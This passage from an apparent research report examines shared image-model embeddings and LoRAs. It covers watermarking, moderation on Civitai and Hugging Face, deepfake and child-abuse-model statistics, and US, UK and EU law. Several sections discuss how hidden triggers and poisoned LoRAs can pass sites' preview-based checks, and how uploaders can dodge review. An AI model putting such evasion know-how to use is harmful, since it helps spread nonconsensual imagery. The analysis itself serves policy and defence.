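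The site or the creator would also have to train a new encoder and decoder for every embedding. Feng and colleagues chose this because an attacker who studied a shared pair could learn to remove or forge marks on many embeddings at once. *LoRA-Key* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that training a watermark for each file is impractical on open sites where people constantly publish new files. It proposes a reusable 48-bit mark that a creator trains once and adds to any number of LoRAs. Because the mark identifies the creator, it can support a claim of ownership but can't show which downloader made a picture.

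## What do sharing sites check, and what does the law require?

Most people who share a customised image model now share a LoRA. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) reports that Civitai, the largest site for such files, hosted 9,948 full models and 221,304 adapters in January 2025. Adapters are small add-on files, including LoRAs and embeddings, and the paper found that most of those on Civitai were LoRAs.

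Two narrower counts suggest that embeddings are a small minority. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found 34,439 models on Civitai tagged "Celebrity", 80% of which were also tagged "LoRA". So at most about 6,900 were embeddings, and that remainder also includes full models and any LoRAs without the tag. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, studied Civitai's bounties, in which users offer payment for a file or a picture. Of 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025, 2,984 asked for a LoRA. Embeddings had their own category, but the study's figure of about 5% combines them with videos, datasets and miscellaneous requests.

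The most downloaded adapter on Civitai in January 2025 was EasyNegative, an embedding with 594,253 downloads. Ten of the top 30 adapters were embeddings, all meant for the negative prompt, and together they had well over two million downloads. Nothing suggests that any of them contains hidden content, though such content would be especially hard to notice in this kind of embedding.

Running totals favour old files, so the ranking probably overstates how much people use embeddings today. Seven of the ten were made for Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in 2022. The newer ones include an embedding for Stable Diffusion XL and one for Pony Diffusion, a popular model derived from it. These base models are still in heavy use, so there are plenty of models that can run an old embedding. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) traced fully synthetic sexual images from an anonymous forum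 in early 2026 and attributed about 42% of them to the Stable Diffusion family, including XL, and 15% to Flux, a newer family.

### No documented case of a deceived downloader

As of December 2026, there appears to be no public report of an embedding that deceived the people who downloaded it, whether through a false label or a hidden trigger.

*Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes the nearest case, citing a 2023 investigation by the news site 404 Media. Some Civitai users had published "coded" embeddings that reproduced particular features and likenesses without disclosing this. The descriptions misled the site's moderators, but the people who wanted the files presumably knew what they were getting. The case shows that creators publish embeddings under misleading descriptions when they have something to gain.

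The lack of other cases is weak evidence of safety, because few people have looked for them. The largest search for harmful image models, reported by Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) in *Monet*, covered eight sites but kept only full models and LoRAs. The closer analysis of Civitai by Hawkins and colleagues covered only LoRAs. Both studies also identified harmful models from uploaders' descriptions, so they would have missed a harmful file with an innocent description.

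On the other hand, a dishonest creator may have little reason to mislabel an embedding, since downloaders soon discover a plainly false label. Propaganda or hidden advertising would be a better motive, but either would need a popular embedding and a change that users didn't notice.

*Customization under Fire* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned LoRAs passed the checks of two sharing sites. This is the closest experimental evidence for embeddings, but it applies only by analogy. Sites check both kinds of file in much the same way, so they would probably miss a malicious embedding too. But a LoRA is far larger and changes the base model's weights, so the result doesn't show that hidden behaviour would work as well in a single vector.

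### Previews, tags and descriptions

Apart from malware scans, sites mostly check what people can see on a model's page. According to Chen and colleagues, automated scanners and human reviewers look at the preview images, and a site may compare new uploads with popular models to catch plagiarism. The sites have no tools for finding functions hidden in a model's numbers.

Under its late-2023 rules, which Gorwa and Veale describe, Civitai sent every uploaded image to Amazon Rekognition, a commercial image-recognition service, which flagged possible adult content. If a model represented a real person or a minor, a human moderator also reviewed new images made with it before they appeared. This extra review seems to have applied only if the uploader had ticked a box declaring that the model represented such a person, so an uploader could avoid it by leaving the box unticked.

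A downloader learns very little about an embedding from these checks. The creator chooses the previews and could even make them with a different file. To keep a trigger word hidden, the creator only has to leave it out of the preview prompts. If an honest creator built a blacklist into an embedding, its previews would look just as ordinary, so the site's operators would not know about the blacklist unless the creator mentioned it.

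Until 2025, Civitai's rules on real people also focused more on pictures than on what a model could do. They prohibited showing a real person in a "mature or suggestive context", but did not prohibit publishing a model of that person without consent. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a creator could therefore publish a model suited to making fake nudes as long as the example images were decent. Nearly 5,000 of the "Celebrity" models also had the tag "sexy".

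Hugging Face had a stricter rule that prohibited content published without the explicit consent of the people it represents. Hawkins and colleagues compared the two sites by examining models with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in their names.

| | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Models examined | 5,158 | 10,191 |
| Stable Diffusion models of real people | 11 | 799 |
| Flux models of real people | 186 | 1,085 |
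| Share of all models examined | 3.8% | 18.5% |

The rule may explain part of the difference, but the sites also attract different users, and the Civitai sample contained only LoRAs. Hugging Face also did not enforce its rule consistently. It still hosted nearly 200 models of real people in December 2024, and none of the descriptions the researchers examined mentioned consent.

Enforcement seems to work better when a site actively looks for a particular kind of file. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse images and removing five to ten such models a month. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site designed for photorealistic pictures of minors.

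LoRA files often include the captions used in training. Wagner and Cetinic looked for these captions in the 40,000 most downloaded files on Civitai. Among the files with readable captions, about 5.6% contained tags that usually refer to sexualised depictions of minors. Sites could search captions automatically, and the researchers recommend vetting such metadata. Caption searches would do little to detect malicious embeddings, because their training captions are bland and need not be in the file.

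Ghosh and colleagues also found gaps in how Civitai enforced its rules on requests, which it calls bounties. Some bounties for images of real people carried a notice stating that only decent, non-commercial images were allowed and that the person could ask for the bounty's removal. The notice was missing from 14% of the ordinary requests and 42% of the sexually explicit ones (10 of 24). Civitai banned all bounties for images of real people in August 2024, but some remained on the site long afterwards.

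### The 2025 ban on models of real people

In May 2025, Civitai banned models designed to reproduce the likeness of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site cited pressure from payment processors and new rules in the United States and Europe. The ban closed the loophole because a model of a real person now broke the rules even if its previews were innocent.

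It affected many files. In Wagner and Cetinic's January 2025 data, 33,804 adapters, or 15%, represented identifiable people. By the end of 2024, users had downloaded "Celebrity" models almost 15 million times and were adding nearly 2,400 new ones a month, according to Hawkins and colleagues. In a sample examined more closely, 96% of the models of real people represented women. Some of the people were barely public figures, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

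The ban did not remove copies that people already had. In April 2024, Civitai had introduced private storage that let users keep access to a file even after the site deleted it. Gorwa and Veale quote a user who responded to an earlier tightening of the rules by spending an hour downloading every celebrity model in his favourites.

404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users soon re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned files to Hugging Face, whose rules already prohibited them. That is at least 25 times the number of models of real people that Hawkins and colleagues had found there the previous December, although their search excluded rarely used models and other model families.

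Wang and colleagues studied the wider problem of harmful models, and by May 2026 they had found 23,947 on eight sites. Of these, 41% had copies on more than one site, and about 12% were still available after their original site had banned them. One archive with no published content policy received a large number of models on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules.

In that study, "harmful" covers anything that at least one of seven sites prohibits or restricts. The largest group, models for sexualised poses, breaks the rules of only some of those sites. The researchers also counted each version and copy separately, so the number of distinct models is smaller. Only 935 entries advertised the likeness of a real person, possibly because the 2025 ban had removed most such models from the main site. However, the study relied on keyword searches, which would miss a model described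 only by the person's name.

Cui and colleagues found a much higher rate of rehosting among the models that forum users were sharing. They collected links to 1,451 sexual models, nearly all on one archive. Of the models there, 63% had been deleted from their original site at least once. That rate may not hold for the archive's whole collection, since users had more reason to link to the archive when a model was no longer available elsewhere. But it shows that deletion often failed to stop the people most determined to misuse a model.

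Removing an embedding would be at least as difficult, since the file is tiny and a trivial change to it defeats a hash blacklist.

A ban on models of real people also protects private individuals less than it would have in 2022. Cui and colleagues found that 56% of the fake sexual images and videos on the forum showed people who were not celebrities. Many newer tools can work from one photograph, without a trained file. Someone abusing a private person's likeness may therefore never need an embedding or a LoRA, in which case neither a sharing site's rules nor a creator's blacklist would affect them.

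### The US Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act, which became law in the United States in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate pictures of an identifiable person without consent, subject to certain conditions. It covers realistic AI fakes as well as photographs.

The Act also gave platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal procedure. The person shown, or someone acting for them, sends a signed request that identifies the picture and states that it was published without consent. The platform must then remove the picture within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, enforces this duty.

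The duty applies to services that mainly provide a forum for user content. A site such as Civitai, where users post images and comment on them, appears to qualify. It is less clear whether a site that mainly hosts models and code does, because the Act's examples of user content are messages, videos, images, games and audio files.

The 48-hour rule applies to a model file only if the file counts as an "intimate visual depiction". The Act takes its definition from earlier federal law, where a visual depiction includes stored data that can be converted into a visual image. The more natural reading is that the Act covers the images on a model's page but not the file, because an embedding can't produce a picture without a base model and a prompt, and the same embedding can produce a portrait or a nude. A lawyer could still argue that an embedding is stored data of the kind the definition covers.

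Someone who finds an embedding of herself on a sharing site can use the Act to have a fake nude on the page removed within 48 hours. If the previews are ordinary portraits, the Act probably gives her no right to have anything removed, even if people use the embedding mainly to make nudes, so she would have to rely on the site's own rules. Civitai's 2025 ban therefore went further than the Act seems to require, which suggests that payment processors influenced the ban at least as much as the new legislation did.

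### UK law on images and on tools

The law in England and Wales on sharing intimate images covers an image that "appears" to show someone in an intimate state, so Gorwa and Veale conclude that it could apply to AI fakes. They leave open whether a model counts as legally equivalent to such an image just because it can produce one, or only if its creator also publishes a prompt that does so.

The rules on child sexual abuse material apply more directly to the file itself. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers computer-made images that look like indecent photographs of children, and also data "capable of conversion" into such images. Gorwa and Veale think a generative model could meet this definition in some circumstances. But the Act's drafters had stored pictures in mind, and an embedding produces a picture only with a model and a prompt, which raises the same difficulty as under the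 US Act.

The Crime and Policing Bill, which the UK government introduced in February 2025, creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply a child sexual abuse image generator, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The definition covers anything made or adapted for creating such images, including information in electronic form. It would therefore cover an embedding trained for that purpose, but not an ordinary embedding of an adult or a general-purpose base model that somebody else could misuse.

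Under the offence, the creator's purpose matters more to a sharing site than the file's format. Hiding that purpose behind a harmless description makes it harder to prove but doesn't change what the offence covers.

UK users lost access to Civitai in 2025. Wagner and Cetinic present this as an example of how a platform's practices can prompt a regulatory response that also affects legitimate users of open image models.

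### The European Union's rules

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a site that hosts other people's files is generally not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about. Once it knows about specific illegal content, it must act quickly to keep that protection. Every hosting service must also give people a way to report illegal content.

Gorwa and Veale explain that a report gives a site specific knowledge only if a careful operator could recognise the illegality from it without a detailed legal or factual investigation. A report about an embedding that openly advertises illegal content may meet this test. An embedding with a hidden trigger would not be recognisable as illegal from its page, so a useful report would have to include the trigger and the pictures it produces. The Act does not impose a general duty to monitor uploads, so a site that knows nothing about the trigger has no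 duty under these rules to look for it.

The Act's strictest duties apply only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Civitai was well below that threshold in late 2024, with 12 to 13 million unique monthly visitors worldwide, according to Ghosh and colleagues. Gorwa and Veale point out that even a small audience can do a great deal of harm with models, because each user can produce any number of pictures and spread them elsewhere.

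The EU's AI Act fits sharing sites poorly. Gorwa and Veale argue that a site is neither the developer nor the user of the models it hosts, and that treating it as a distributor would conflict with the rules that protect hosts from liability. The Act also requires providers of image generators to mark their output as artificial. The publisher of an embedding can't guarantee that images made with it are marked, because the downloader controls the software that makes them.

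A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise making and publicly sharing fake sexual images without consent, where this is likely to cause serious harm. Member states have until June 2027 to put it into national law. Like the US Act, it mainly covers the resulting material.

These American, British and European rules are mostly meant to protect the people shown in pictures. They barely cover someone who installs an embedding labelled as a teapot and gets an obscene picture, and none of the provisions described here requires a site to test whether an embedding matches its label.

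### Moderation before publication

The main argument for checking files at upload is that removing them later works badly. Cui and colleagues draw this conclusion from the 63% figure and recommend that sites focus on stopping harmful models before publication. Someone may copy a file within a few hours of its publication, and the site cannot get that copy back.

Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that sharing sites foreseeably worsen the harm from fake sexual videos if they don't actively moderate models designed to make them. A small number of sites distribute most of the models people use for these videos, so these sites can affect how easy the models are to obtain. Kamachee and colleagues accept that no safeguard is perfect, but argue that ones that add effort and delay still prevent some abuse.

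Hawkins and colleagues traced all the "Celebrity" models to 2,804 accounts, one of which had uploaded 975. Closing the most active accounts could slow the supply considerably, although their owners could open new ones. About half of the accounts had uploaded only one such model, and their owners may be easier to deter.

Gorwa and Veale's first objection is that a model has many possible uses. A moderator can judge it by the use its creator intended, by misuse that has already happened, or by what it could be used for. Intention is the easiest to assess because the title and description often reveal it, but a dishonest creator can make both misleading. Evidence of misuse appears only after someone has been harmed. Judging by possible use catches the most files but also bans many harmless ones, since almost any embedding of a person could help make a fake nude.

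This objection is strongest for a general-purpose base model. An embedding usually represents one subject, so a site has less legitimate use to weigh against the harm. It could reasonably refuse an embedding of a private person if its creator can't show that the person consented. Hawkins and colleagues suggest requiring evidence of consent before publication, but checking it would be difficult. Ghosh and colleagues found four bounties whose posters said they were requesting depictions of themselves or their spouse, and the site had no way of confirming this with the person concerned.

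A second objection is that sites lack the resources to check uploads. Civitai reportedly had fewer than ten employees when Gorwa and Veale wrote, and working out how people might misuse a model takes time and expertise. But a basic check of labels takes much less. The site had 221,304 adapters in January 2025, uploaded over about 26 months, which averages roughly 280 a day. If a program generated four pictures from each and a person spent one minute comparing them with the description, the work would take less than five hours a day. The true figure would be higher, because uploads were increasing and the site had already deleted some files, but a company of that size could probably still manage it.

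Such a check would catch many plainly false labels, but it would miss hidden triggers and embeddings that produce a stranger's face under somebody else's name. It also wouldn't work for negative embeddings. Trigger searches and concept audits would take a site far longer.

Stricter moderation can also remove legitimate work. Gorwa and Veale describe how Hugging Face took down a voice model of the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, citing the licence of the software behind it. They warn that people with commercial or political motives can use vague rules to have satire removed. A ban on all models of real people avoids vague judgements, but it also blocks embeddings of politicians meant for cartoons.

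Finally, a strict site may drive its users to one with no rules, as the move to the archive in April 2025 shows. But losing a large site still matters. Gorwa and Veale note that Civitai was popular because it was easy to search and showed sample pictures for each model, and a casual user may not follow a banned file elsewhere. They suggest that governments and campaigners could press the worst sites through the companies that provide their hosting, advertising and payments. Civitai's 2025 ban suggests that payment companies, at least, have influence over a site that depends on them.
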